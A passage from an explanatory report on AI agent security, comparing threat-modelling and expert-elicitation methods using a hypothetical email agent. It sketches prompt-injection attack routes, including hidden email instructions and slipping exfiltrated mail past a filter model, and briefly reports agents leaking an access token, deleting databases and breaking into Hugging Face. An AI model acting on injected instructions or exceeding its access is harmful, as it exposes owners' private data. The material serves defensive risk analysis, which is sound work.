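Even when someone can estimate the odds, a rare harm may account for most of the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company's agent makes ten mistakes a year that cost $200 each to repair, and has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a $5 million theft. The mistakes cost $2,000 a year, and the theft costs an average of $10,000 a year. But the company has a 98% chance of seeing no theft in ten years, and its staff could then honestly report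 that the agent causes only small problems.

This reply to Schneier uses the probability of theft, so it doesn't rely on worst-case thinking as he defines it, but it depends heavily on that probability. If the chance of theft were 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be $1,000, half the cost of the ordinary mistakes. Legal Planet's *New Approaches to Analyzing Uncertainty* warns that policy analysis often assumes extreme harms are highly unlikely, which would make a figure like 1 in 5,000 seem safer than it is.

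The main issue in the trifecta dispute is the difference between possible and probable harm. Willison has shown many times that the theft is possible, while a developer who says they have seen no disaster is making a claim about how often it happens. The distinction also matters for OpenClaw's pairing flaw and for auto mode, where one working attack and 720 failed ones are both informative. If both sides estimate the probability of the same harm over the same period and their estimates differ, they disagree about facts, and evidence or careful expert judgement can narrow the disagreement.

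### Attacks, accidents and their victims

People can learn little about attacks from evidence about accidents. Anthropic's internal log includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another in which an agent attempted to change the structure of a live database. Daily use can reveal mistakes like these, but it can't reveal what Rehberger could make the same agent do by attacking it.

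The precautions also differ. A backup helps after an accidental deletion but doesn't undo the theft of a secret, and a filter for hidden instructions wouldn't have prevented the deletion of Lemkin's database. Narrow credentials limit both kinds of harm, which is one reason developers and researchers both often recommend them.

This difference affects the auto mode dispute, since Willison was more worried about prompt injection than about accidents. It also explains part of the argument over agents that "went rogue". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were attackers from that company's side, but for OpenAI the break-in was an accident. People who use only one of these descriptions will probably disagree with people who use only the other about what went wrong.

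The two sides are also sometimes discussing different people's risk. In the auto mode and trifecta disputes, a defence that helps the average user may not stop a determined attacker, and in the OpenClaw dispute the two sides had different installations in mind. People at higher risk may not realise it. Someone who maintains a small software package may have nothing worth stealing, yet be a good target because thousands of people install the package.

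### What products promise and what users believe

In the disputes over auto mode and Copilot, the developers relied on what they had told users, while critics doubted that users had understood it. OpenClaw's warnings also raise the question of whether users understand them. The wording of a promise is easy to check, but claims about what users believe require evidence about users, and the people who comment on such disputes are not typical users.

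*Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of developers' comments among the recent studies. The team gathered 14,253 comments about GitHub Copilot from Stack Overflow, Hacker News and Reddit, then searched them for 266 security terms, which left 3,360 candidates. One researcher read all the candidates from Stack Overflow and Hacker News, and ChatGPT labelled them as a check. Reddit had too many to read, so the team first narrowed them to comments containing one of six words that had worked well on the other sites, such as "leak" and "trust".

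The final set had 383 comments from June 2021 to March 2025: 193 from Reddit, 170 from Hacker News and 20 from Stack Overflow. Software sorted them into 11 clusters of similar comments. A researcher then read the small clusters in full and samples of the larger ones, and combined them into four areas of concern, which a second researcher with security expertise reviewed. Each row below shows where the comments about one concern came from:

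| Concern | Reddit | Hacker News | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or tampered training data | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Insecure code suggestions | 38% | 54% | 7% |
| Licences and credit for code | 66% | 34% | None |
| Misplaced trust and overdependence | 67% | 30% | Almost none |

The 67% is a share of 383 comments, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of Reddit users worry about misplaced trust. Those comments are 2.7% of the ones collected, but that isn't the share of developers with concerns either, because most comments were about other things and the search missed some. The team also removed usernames from the final data, so the data can't show how many people wrote the comments.

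The study is mainly about a tool that suggests code, and its comments end just as programming agents were coming into wide use. Prompt injection appeared less often than other concerns, and deleted databases are not among the four areas. A developer who said little about agents' dangers in 2023 may not have had an agent to use. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also caution that their results describe only people active on these three sites. Vocal posters don't represent developers as a whole, and neither do the people who argued about auto mode on Hacker News or about the trifecta on LessWrong.

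A smaller study compared what developers said about security with what they did. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them use Google's coding agent Gemini CLI on tasks with security problems that the instructions didn't mention. None of the 14 asked for secure code in their first prompt, even though the interview had just covered the subject. Only two noticed an unmentioned problem. One saw that the agent's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile, and the other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained.

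Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. The interviews support this, but the study had no group working without an assistant, so it can't show how much difference the assistant made. The developers had at most five years' experience, and their code was never going to be used. One said he wouldn't have accepted the same result at work.

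Participants had mixed views on agents' permissions. One developer was alarmed to realise during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. Another had already removed his agent's permission to write files after it made changes he didn't want. So some users know less about an agent's powers than its documentation assumes, while others choose to restrict them. A sample of 15 is too small to show how common either group is, but the first developer's surprise is a reason not to treat a warning in a manual as proof that users have accepted a risk.

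### Who should pay for prevention

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. In the MCP dispute, both sides agree on the mechanism but disagree about whether protection against misuse belongs in the shared code or in each product. Changing the shared code would be less of a burden overall than protecting each product separately if the change prevented many mistakes and broke few products. But Anthropic would face the complaints about products that stopped working, while much of the benefit would go to other companies.

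The same conflict appears in the other cases. A default sandbox in OpenClaw would probably bring its volunteers more complaints. Railway's delay on deletions protects careless customers but makes everyone wait. Auto mode spares users from reading prompts, but they bear most of the loss if the classifier makes a mistake.

In a company, the person who adopts an agent may not be the one who must check its work. A developer in Bappy and colleagues' study complained that executives were pushing AI tools without understanding their weaknesses. The researchers suggest that the tools should review their own code for security after writing it, and that employers should provide training and checklists. Both measures would ease the burden on individual developers, but someone would have to pay for the extra computing and time.

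## Methods for listing threats: STRIDE, attack trees, misuse cases and STPA

People in these disputes often argued about how bad things could get before anyone had said what needed protecting, or from whom. Engineers have set procedures for getting a group to write this down first. In these procedures, which they call threat elicitation, the group lists, describes and compares the ways a system could cause harm.

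STRIDE, attack trees and misuse cases come from security engineering and assume that somebody is attacking the system. STPA, which comes from the study of accidents, does not. A simple agent can illustrate how the methods differ. It reads a small-business owner's mailbox, answers routine questions from customers, and can send email without asking her first.

### STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE and routinely uses it on its own products. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen divide the method into four steps.

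The analysts start by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows outside people and systems, running programs, stored data, and the flows of information between them. They usually mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different levels of trust. For the email agent, one boundary lies between the public and the mail server, because anyone can send an email. The analysts also write down their assumptions, for example that only the owner can log in to the mailbox.

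Next, they match each element with the kinds of threat that can affect it. For outside people, these are spoofing and repudiation, since someone can impersonate them and they can deny what they did. Stored data and data flows are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and a running program is open to all six. A modest diagram of the email agent might have two outside parties (the owner and her correspondents), two programs (the agent and the mail server), one mailbox and seven data flows. That makes 12 elements and 40 combinations to check. Six of them concern the agent itself:

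| Kind of threat | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone pass as another person or program? | A stranger writes under the accountant's name and asks for last year's invoices |
| Tampering | Could someone alter data without permission? | Hidden text in an email changes the notes the agent keeps for later tasks |
| Repudiation | Could someone deny having done something? | Nobody can show whether the owner or the agent sent a message |
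| Information disclosure | Could someone see private data? | The agent quotes a confidential email in its reply to a customer |
| Denial of service | Could someone make the system unavailable? | A flood of mail uses up the owner's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Could someone gain powers they shouldn't have? | A stranger who may only write to the owner gets to send mail in her name |

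In the third step, the analysts turn each combination into concrete threats, using a catalogue of typical ones, and discard any that their assumptions rule out. Finally, they write up the remaining threats.

Prompt injection could go in several rows of the table. It is a kind of spoofing, because a stranger's text passes for the owner's request, and it also gives the stranger the owner's powers. Which row it goes in matters little as long as it is listed. But the categories are much older than AI agents, and someone who had never heard of prompt injection might work through all 40 combinations without thinking of it.

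### Attack trees

Bruce Schneier described attack trees in 1999. Gadyatskaya and Trujillo-Rasua summarise the structure in *New Directions in Attack Tree Research*. Analysts put a single goal that an attacker might have at the root and split it into smaller steps until they reach actions that need no further splitting. The attacker has to complete every step below an AND node, but only one of the steps below an OR node.

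For the email agent, the attacker's goal might be to read the owner's private mail. The tree could begin with an OR between two routes:

- Log in with a stolen password.
- Get the agent to send the mail out (AND):
  - put hidden instructions in an email that the agent reads;
  - get the agent to follow them;
  - get the resulting message past a filter on outgoing mail.

The output is a diagram of the possible routes. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, researchers have also worked out ways to calculate an attack's cost, impact and likelihood from them. The calculation starts with an estimate for each of the lowest steps. These are invented:

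| Step | Chance of success | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Log in with a stolen password | 2% | $200 |
| Put hidden instructions in an email | 90% | $1 |
| Get the agent to follow them | 5% | $100 |
| Get past the outgoing filter | 50% | $50 |

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing an AND is the product of their chances:

*P*(AND) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

An attacker fails at an OR only if every route fails, so the chance of success is

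*P*(OR) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

The route through the agent therefore has a 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.3%, chance of success. An attacker who tries both this route and the stolen password once has a 1 − 0.98 × 0.9775, or about 4.2%, chance. If each email is an independent attempt, an attacker who sends twenty has about a 37% chance of succeeding through the agent alone.

Independence is often a poor assumption. If the outgoing filter is a language model similar to the agent, a text that fools one may well fool the other. In the extreme case, every text that gets past the agent also gets past the filter, and the chance of getting past both is 5% instead of 2.5%. At an OR node, the formula instead overstates the attacker's chances if two routes tend to succeed together.

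The attacker's lowest cost is simpler to calculate. Analysts add up the costs at an AND and take the cheapest route at an OR. Here the route through the agent costs $151, less than the $200 for the password. If the owner buys a better filter that costs the attacker $300 to get past, the route through the agent costs $401 and the password becomes the cheapest route. Spending more on the filter then won't raise the attacker's lowest cost.

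Two analysts can easily draw different attack trees for the same system. *A Manual for Attack Trees* (Sonderen, 2019) attributes this significant variation to analysts' reliance on personal experience. An omitted attack route counts as impossible in any calculation based on the tree, so an incomplete tree makes the system look safer than it is.

Safety engineers use the same structure for accidents and call it a fault tree. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (2021) illustrates both with a wooden gate. The gate can fail because its planks rot or its hinges rust, and the hinges rust only if they are iron, the air is humid and enough time passes. An attacker might instead crack the planks or dislodge the hinges with a crowbar. A fault tree for the email agent could start with private mail reaching the wrong person, which happens if the agent picks the wrong contact and nobody checks the address.

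### Misuse cases

Software designers often describe a system through use cases, short accounts of how someone uses it to get something done. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed writing a hostile version beside each one. Analysts ask how someone could exploit or disrupt each use case, and record who would do it and in what steps. They then add measures that would prevent or detect the misuse. Scandariato and colleagues point out that the method relies on experts' creative thinking and provides no catalogue of threats to work through.

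In one intended use of the email agent, a customer asks about an order, and the agent looks up earlier messages and replies. In the hostile version, the customer also asks for "the full correspondence about this account", which includes the owner's private discussion of the customer's debts. This attack requires no hidden text. The owner could let the agent search only messages that the customer sent or received, and a log of what the agent quoted would help her detect the misuse later.

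This method suits people who know the business but not computer security, since they can start from tasks they understand. It also shows the agent's benefits alongside the threats, so someone who wants to forbid the agent from reading old mail can see that it would then be unable to answer the customer.

### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find the causes of accidents in advance. She started from the idea that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components control one another badly.

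The analysts first agree on the losses they refuse to accept. For the email agent, these might include private mail reaching someone with no right to it, or a customer relying on a promise the owner never made. They also describe the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss, such as an unapproved price offer leaving the mailbox.

They then draw a diagram of who controls what. The owner controls the agent through instructions and settings, the agent controls the mail server through commands, and information about the results should travel back up. For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

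| Way of being unsafe | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Someone gives the command when they shouldn't | The agent sends a contract to the wrong Sam |
| Nobody gives it when someone should | The agent doesn't forward a customer's cancellation |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends a quote before the owner has corrected the price |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps sending payment reminders after the customer has paid |

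The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could happen. The agent might be wrong about the situation, for example because the payment appears in a system it can't read or because an attacker's email misled it. The analysis can therefore include prompt injection without depending on it. It produces a set of unsafe commands and their causes, from which the analysts derive rules for the design.

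STPA suits the cases of deleted data better than the other methods. At PocketOS, the unsafe command was a deletion with immediate effect. Analysts using STPA would have had to ask how the agent could know what it was deleting and who could still stop it. STRIDE's definitions mostly refer to someone who wants to do harm, and nobody at PocketOS wanted to do harm.

### How many threats STRIDE users find

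Scandariato and colleagues measured how well beginners use STRIDE. Over three years they observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, with about 50 pages of documentation. They had attended three 2.5-hour lectures, more training than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received. In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version with login and access controls.

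Two of the researchers decided which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the system, then compared each team's report with that list. One of them did this alone in the third year. These are averages across the teams:

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the teams found | 36% | 31% |
| Correct threats per hour, not counting time spent writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |

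The students listed few false threats but missed about two-thirds of the real ones. In the first two years, one team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more time didn't reliably find more. Most students rated the steps easy or normal in difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the listing step harder tended to do better at it.

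The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue. That made the scoring consistent, but if a team had found a real threat that wasn't in the catalogue, it would have counted as an error. The study therefore shows how thoroughly students apply a known list. People are still discovering new kinds of attack on agents, so it is just as important to know how often a method leads to threats that aren't on the list.

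There was also no group working without STRIDE, so we can't tell from the 36% whether the method helped. The third year's results hint that it did. Before using STRIDE, all four teams assumed that some kind of login existed, although the assignment had asked them to specify it. Afterwards they asked for strong passwords, encrypted connections and automatic logout, and considered how customers could tell that the website was genuine. But they had also had more time to think about the system, and four teams are too few to generalise from.

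### Attack trees compared with misuse cases

Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with their own method, misuse cases, in a controlled experiment with 63 students. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the students tended to list more threats with attack trees but didn't prefer either method. The result is more credible because it favoured attack trees over the researchers' own method. However, Opdahl and Sindre didn't assess the quality of the threats, so some of the extra ones may have been wrong or irrelevant.

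In a later experiment, practitioners did the tasks at their own workplace. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports that they too tended to find more threats with attack trees, while misuse cases led them to threats from earlier stages of development. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) mentions that the difference in the number of threats found wasn't statistically significant in one of the two comparisons.

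*A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites both as evidence that attack trees allow "better analysis". That overstates the student experiment, at least, because a longer list isn't necessarily better. The finding about early stages may be more useful to someone planning an agent. Deciding early whether the email agent should be able to write to strangers at all could remove the need for a filter that someone would otherwise analyze in detail with an attack tree.

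None of these experiments tested STPA, and none involved AI agents.

### Threat modelling in seven Dutch organisations

Professional teams seldom follow the methods as closely as students who are being graded. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 people with security roles at seven large organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and transport. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the research and supplied the contacts. All the participants were directly involved in threat modelling, so they probably viewed it more favourably than their colleagues did.

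They mostly used STRIDE, but as a prompt for discussion, without going through every combination of element and threat. One said the time required grew rapidly with the number of data flows. Sessions usually ended when nobody could think of anything else or when the group had covered the whole diagram. Running out of ideas is weak evidence that a list is complete, given how much Scandariato's students missed while believing they had done well.

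The participants valued the discussion more than the resulting document. Developers became more aware of security, and drawing the diagram often revealed that the existing documentation was out of date or missing. Participants said that in one case, threat modelling before a purchase had later prevented a ransomware attack. One participant said that "worst-case thinking really needs to be taught", which suggests that developers who dismiss a researcher's worst case may not be in the habit of looking for one.

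The follow-up was less impressive. The development team usually had to act on the findings by itself, and how much it did depended on its other priorities. One participant said that a product owner didn't find the work exciting enough. Another saw a risk that each team would assume a different one would deal with a problem. Managers and incident responders rarely attended the sessions, although two participants thought the responders would be particularly useful.

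Participants also had no clear way to judge how serious a threat was. One said that even with a framework for evaluating risk, teams "would still be guessing it". Thirteen participants are too few to show how common these problems are, but they work at large organisations with dedicated security staff, so a small company that has just given an agent access to its mailbox is unlikely to be better organised.

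### Versions made for AI agents

Several research groups have argued that the older methods don't suit agents. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) object that STRIDE treats a system's structure as fixed, while an agent plans, remembers and changes its behaviour as it works.

The simplest response is to add a category to STRIDE. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents, which covers prompt injection, poisoned memory, unsafe use of tools and interference with the model's reasoning. An analyst applying it to the email agent would at least have to ask about hidden instructions. ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several models list possible threats from a diagram of the system, and another model combines their lists.

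Bandara and colleagues call the results accurate, but they don't report how many threats the system found or missed. They trained the models on about 1,200 computer-generated examples and set aside a sixth of them for testing. Their published evaluation consists of training graphs, which they say show signs of overfitting, and a few sample answers from before and after training. The later answers list more threats, but without a comparison with human analysts, we can't tell whether a business owner could rely on them.

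*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but redefines them. Tampering, for example, now means poisoning training data, and elevation of privilege means getting past a model's safety training. Some of the new definitions are too narrow for an agent. Information disclosure now means recovering a model's training data, but the owner of the email agent would worry about disclosure of her emails.

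Their test system, a chatbot that read customers' emails, was quite close to the email agent, though it ran in a sandbox for an invented company. They tried 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they cleaned up the retrieved text and marked it off from the instructions, the rate fell to 15%. Some of the rates for individual kinds of attack don't correspond to a whole number of attempts, so they were presumably rounded. The drop is evidence that the fixes worked against those prompts, but not much evidence that STRIDE-AI is good at finding threats, because prompt injection was already well known and any competent tester would have tried it.

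MAESTRO divides an agent into seven layers and has analysts look for threats in each layer and between them. The layers are the underlying model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment, monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of people and other agents. This could help with the email agent, because an attack might start in a customer's message, be saved in the agent's notes and do harm only days later.

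Zambare and colleagues applied MAESTRO to one prototype agent that monitors network traffic. They attacked the agent by replaying traffic to overload it and by altering its log file to corrupt its memory. Both attacks degraded its performance, and the researchers concluded from this that MAESTRO is workable. But they built the agent and chose the attacks themselves, and the attacks' success doesn't show that MAESTRO was needed to find them. Their table of threats also uses layers such as "Memory" and "Reasoning" that aren't among MAESTRO's seven.

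Leo, Dykyi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) published a more thorough evaluation in *THREATFOREST*. Their system reads an application's source code, lists threats, draws an attack tree for them, and matches each step with a technique from a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They ran it on seven sample applications and had three AI raters score the results. A fourth model could confirm or lower the scores but not raise them.

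On a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good, the threats, trees and proposed fixes averaged between 0.63 and 0.68. The raters accepted only 29% of the system's matches with known techniques. Leo and colleagues, who built the system, report that a single request to the same underlying model reached 63% on matching but covered fewer threats. Their system listed exactly 12 threats for every application, which suggests that the number comes from its design and not from how much danger each application faces.

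ThreatForest also gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities along the tree. It bases them on factors such as how closely a step's wording resembles the matched technique and what priority the system gave the fix. The probabilities don't draw on records of real attacks, and the wording comparison is the same one that produced the poor matches. They might help someone decide which part of a tree to read first, but they aren't estimates of how often an attack would succeed.

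Grofsky (2025) compared threats generated by AegisShield, a general tool that automates STRIDE, with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The tool's threats resembled the experts', and it matched 85.4% of its own threats with a known technique. The resemblance is encouraging, but it can't show whether the tool would notice threats the experts had missed. The 85.4% is harder to interpret, because ThreatForest found a match for nearly every step and most of those matches were poor.

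### What a list of threats leaves open

All of these methods require a group to write down what it is protecting. STRIDE and STPA also require a diagram, so the group has to decide where untrusted text enters the system and what that text can reach. In the MCP dispute, the diagram would have had to show who could write to the configuration file.

The assumptions may be the most useful part. Two of Scandariato's teams listed different threats to the newspaper system, and both lists could be correct, because one team assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which removed some threats, and the other assumed that it shared its storage with others, which added some. In the dispute over OpenClaw's pairing flaw, a written list of assumptions would have shown that the two sides had different installations in mind. But Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in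 STRIDE security threat modeling*, observe that in practice analysts leave their assumptions implicit.

These methods don't determine who should prevent a threat. After the PocketOS deletion, everyone involved might have agreed on what went wrong and still disagreed about who should have prevented it. STPA comes closest, because analysts link each unsafe command to whoever or whatever gives it. But if several parties could have stopped the command, choosing among them depends on cost and fairness.

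The methods also don't supply the likelihood of a threat. STRIDE, misuse cases and STPA produce lists without probabilities. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply a likelihood score by an impact score, each from 1 to 5, but they admit that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement. Attack trees have a place for probabilities, and the result depends heavily on the values people enter. In Anthropic's published tests, the success rate of prompt injection ranged from 0.09% to 19.03%, depending on the model and its protections. If those figures replace the invented 5% in the email agent's tree, the chance of a theft through the agent ranges from about 0.04% to 8.6% per attempt, so two people who agree on every branch of the tree could still reach estimates that differ by a factor of about 200.

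## Methods for estimating likelihood when experts disagree

An attack tree shows which probabilities a group needs, but not their values. Tests on particular models can supply some of these values. Nobody has data on others, such as how many criminals will write to small businesses' agents next year or how fast they will improve on a failed attempt.

When there are few accidents to count, as in nuclear power, analysts estimate likelihoods by questioning experts under fixed rules, a practice called structured expert judgement. It only works for questions whose answers could later be observed. For the email agent, one such question might be: "Of 1,000 small businesses that let an agent answer their email throughout 2027, how many will lose private mail because the agent obeyed a hidden instruction?" This specifies the event, the period and who is at risk.

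### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how experts read the same briefing and each send in an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high or low figures, and the experts revise their estimates. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), the rounds continue until the experts agree or stop revising.

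The first round of estimates is private because people tend to adjust towards the first figure they hear, especially if it comes from someone senior. If a well-known researcher opened a meeting by saying "200 in 1,000", the facilitator might get several estimates that all reflect that one opinion. Private estimates also leave a record, so anyone can check later how much people changed their minds after the discussion.

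The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi in which the experts talk to one another. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, wrote about it with conservation and natural resource management in mind. The letters stand for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the evidence and privately writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range.
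2. Discuss: the experts see one another's figures and reasons and talk about the differences.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of figures.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion isn't meant to produce a consensus. Its purpose is to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) justifies asking four questions instead of one as a way to reduce overconfidence. Ranges also show whether two people really disagree. Suppose a developer's best guess is 1 business in 1,000 and a researcher's is 20 in 1,000. If the developer's range is 0 to 30 per 1,000 and the researcher's is 1 to 100, each finds the other's guess plausible. If the ranges are 0 to 2 and 15 to 30, at least one of them is wrong, and the discussion should try to identify the error.

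The formula used to combine experts' estimates can affect the result more than their discussion does. Suppose that after discussion, five experts estimate that 1, 2, 5, 20 and 200 businesses in 1,000 will be harmed. The median is 5, but the average is about 46, almost entirely because of the highest estimate. Since a rare harm can account for most of the expected loss, disregarding that estimate may be a mistake, and it is safer to publish all five.

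### Two groups, two answers

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the IDEA protocol on a question about criminals who use AI. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had a language model that could solve a given hacking exercise but nothing harder. They did this for five exercises, with the fastest human team's time ranging from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours.

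Seven experts, split into two groups, completed the two-hour online workshop. For each exercise, they had seven and a half minutes alone, five minutes to discuss and two and a half to revise. The discussion may have cleared up at least one misunderstanding. On the easiest exercise, one expert first estimated 75%, while everyone else estimated between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert changed the estimate to 30%. Murray and colleagues later discarded two experts' answers because those two had misread the question.

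These are the remaining estimates for the two hardest exercises, from three experts in group A and two in group B:

| | Group A before discussion | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hardest exercise | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |
| Hardest exercise | 65–75% | 70–75% | 37–38% | 38% |

On the second-hardest exercise, discussion brought estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were tidy, isolated puzzles and real malware development is messier. One member of group B wrote that the earlier discussion had changed what they looked for in the hardest exercise, so even the private estimates for that exercise weren't fully independent.

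If the researchers had used only one group, they would have seen the experts converge and might have taken that as a sign of accuracy. The result shows that agreement within a panel can depend on who happens to be on it, but five people are too few to show how common this is.

The experts' reasons were more useful than their probability estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. Developers and security researchers had the same facts but disagreed about how well success in an exercise predicts success in a real attack. A controlled trial that gave only some participants a model could test this directly.

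### Nine experts on ransomware

For a larger study covering a whole attack, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and nine accepted. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. The quantities included the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of completing each step and the damage. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again.

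The experts differed much more about quantities, such as how many attackers there would be, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert apparently ignored the starting value for attacks without AI and gave a figure three times lower.

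The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people who know their view is unusual might. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts' ranges were a poor guide to how likely they were to differ from the group.

Lorenz and Fritz later analysed the answers from both rounds. On their measure, the spread among the human experts fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. The discussion therefore changed some experts' answers, but most of the disagreement remained.

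Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the study with panels of simulated experts, played by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both panels gave strangely low figures for the ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they wanted the amount paid by those who pay, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median, so the apparent disagreement about crime had come from different readings of the question.

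Simulated panels could save time, since a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. But simulated experts' estimates vary too little. In tests with known answers, their ranges contained the correct answer in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. A small company might use a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before it pays for human experts, but it shouldn't treat the panel's agreement as certainty.

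GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was that at least one data-destroying worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. Their median probability roughly tripled when they were asked to assume that attackers could widely use AI to develop the most powerful kind of exploit, which spreads without anyone clicking on anything. Conditional questions like this let people who disagree about what AI can do compare their views on the consequences of a given capability.

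All these studies concern criminals who use AI, not agents that leak their owners' data, so the owner of an email agent can reuse the procedures but not the numbers.

### Cooke's classical model

A simple average gives a careless expert as much weight as a careful one. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by their performance. *Expert Elicitation* explains that experts answer the questions of interest together with calibration questions from the same field, whose true answers the analysts know.

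For each calibration question, an expert usually gives three values: a low one that the truth should fall below 5% of the time, a middle one it should fall below half the time, and a high one it should exceed 5% of the time. Analysts then calculate two scores. The calibration score measures how well the expert's ranges fit the true answers. The information score measures how narrow the ranges are compared with an even spread over all the values under consideration. An expert's weight is proportional to the product:

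weight = (calibration × information) / (the sum of these products for all experts)

Suppose two experts, Dana and Lee, each answer ten calibration questions. Dana gives narrow ranges and misses the truth six times, while Lee gives wider ones and misses once. The information scores here are invented:

| | Ideal | Dana | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the low value | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Between the low and middle values | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
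| Between the middle and high values | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Calibration score | | 0.0018 | 0.68 |
| Information score | | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight | | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, analysts compare the share of answers in each row, *s*, with the ideal share, *p*. For *N* questions they compute

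2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and look up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Dana's result is about 15.0 and Lee's about 1.5.

Dana's ranges are twice as informative, but that can't make up for a calibration score nearly 400 times lower. Calibration scores often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a small factor, so experts can't gain much by pretending to be certain. Of the three experts in a teaching example from TU Delft's *The information score of the DM*, the one with the highest information score had a calibration score of about 0.00004 and received less than 0.01% of the weight.

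This severity is also the main complaint about the method. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) objects that performance weights often give influence to only a very small minority of experts, and in many cases to only one. If Lee overlooked something about criminals' motives, the combined estimate would omit it too. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies since 2006, when tested on calibration questions that analysts had held back. But success was again measured by the product of calibration and information, so the test partly favours performance weights, which are designed to do well on that measure.

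*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists a 2012 study that applied Cooke's model to information security risks. For agents, the calibration questions could come from results that vendors have not yet published. For example, before Anthropic released its tester study in August, practitioners and researchers could have predicted what share of the dangerous commands the testers would refuse. The answer was 13.6%, so people who predicted 60%, give or take ten points, would have had evidence that they were too certain.

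### Agreeing beforehand on what would change minds

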